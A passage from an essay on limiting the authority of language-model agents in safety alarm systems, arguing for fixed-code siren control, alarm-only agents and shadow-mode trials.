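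Bounded use is another answer. If fixed code controls the siren, nobody has to predict the model's hallucinations to know that a reading of 180 ppm will trigger it. Canale similarly concludes, for security, that a model is usable at the end of a system whose policy has already limited the model's authority. The moratorium argument remains strong against any agent that can cancel an alarm or issue an all-clear on its own. It is weaker against an agent that can only raise alarms, whose worst direct effect is extra false alarms, provided the fixed text reaches people before the model's explanation.

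A site can also gain real-world experience without giving the model any authority, by running the agent in a shadow mode like Penda's while the fixed rule controls the siren. The site would find in the log many of the failures that Cummings expects to appear only in deployment, but it would not learn how staff would react to the messages.
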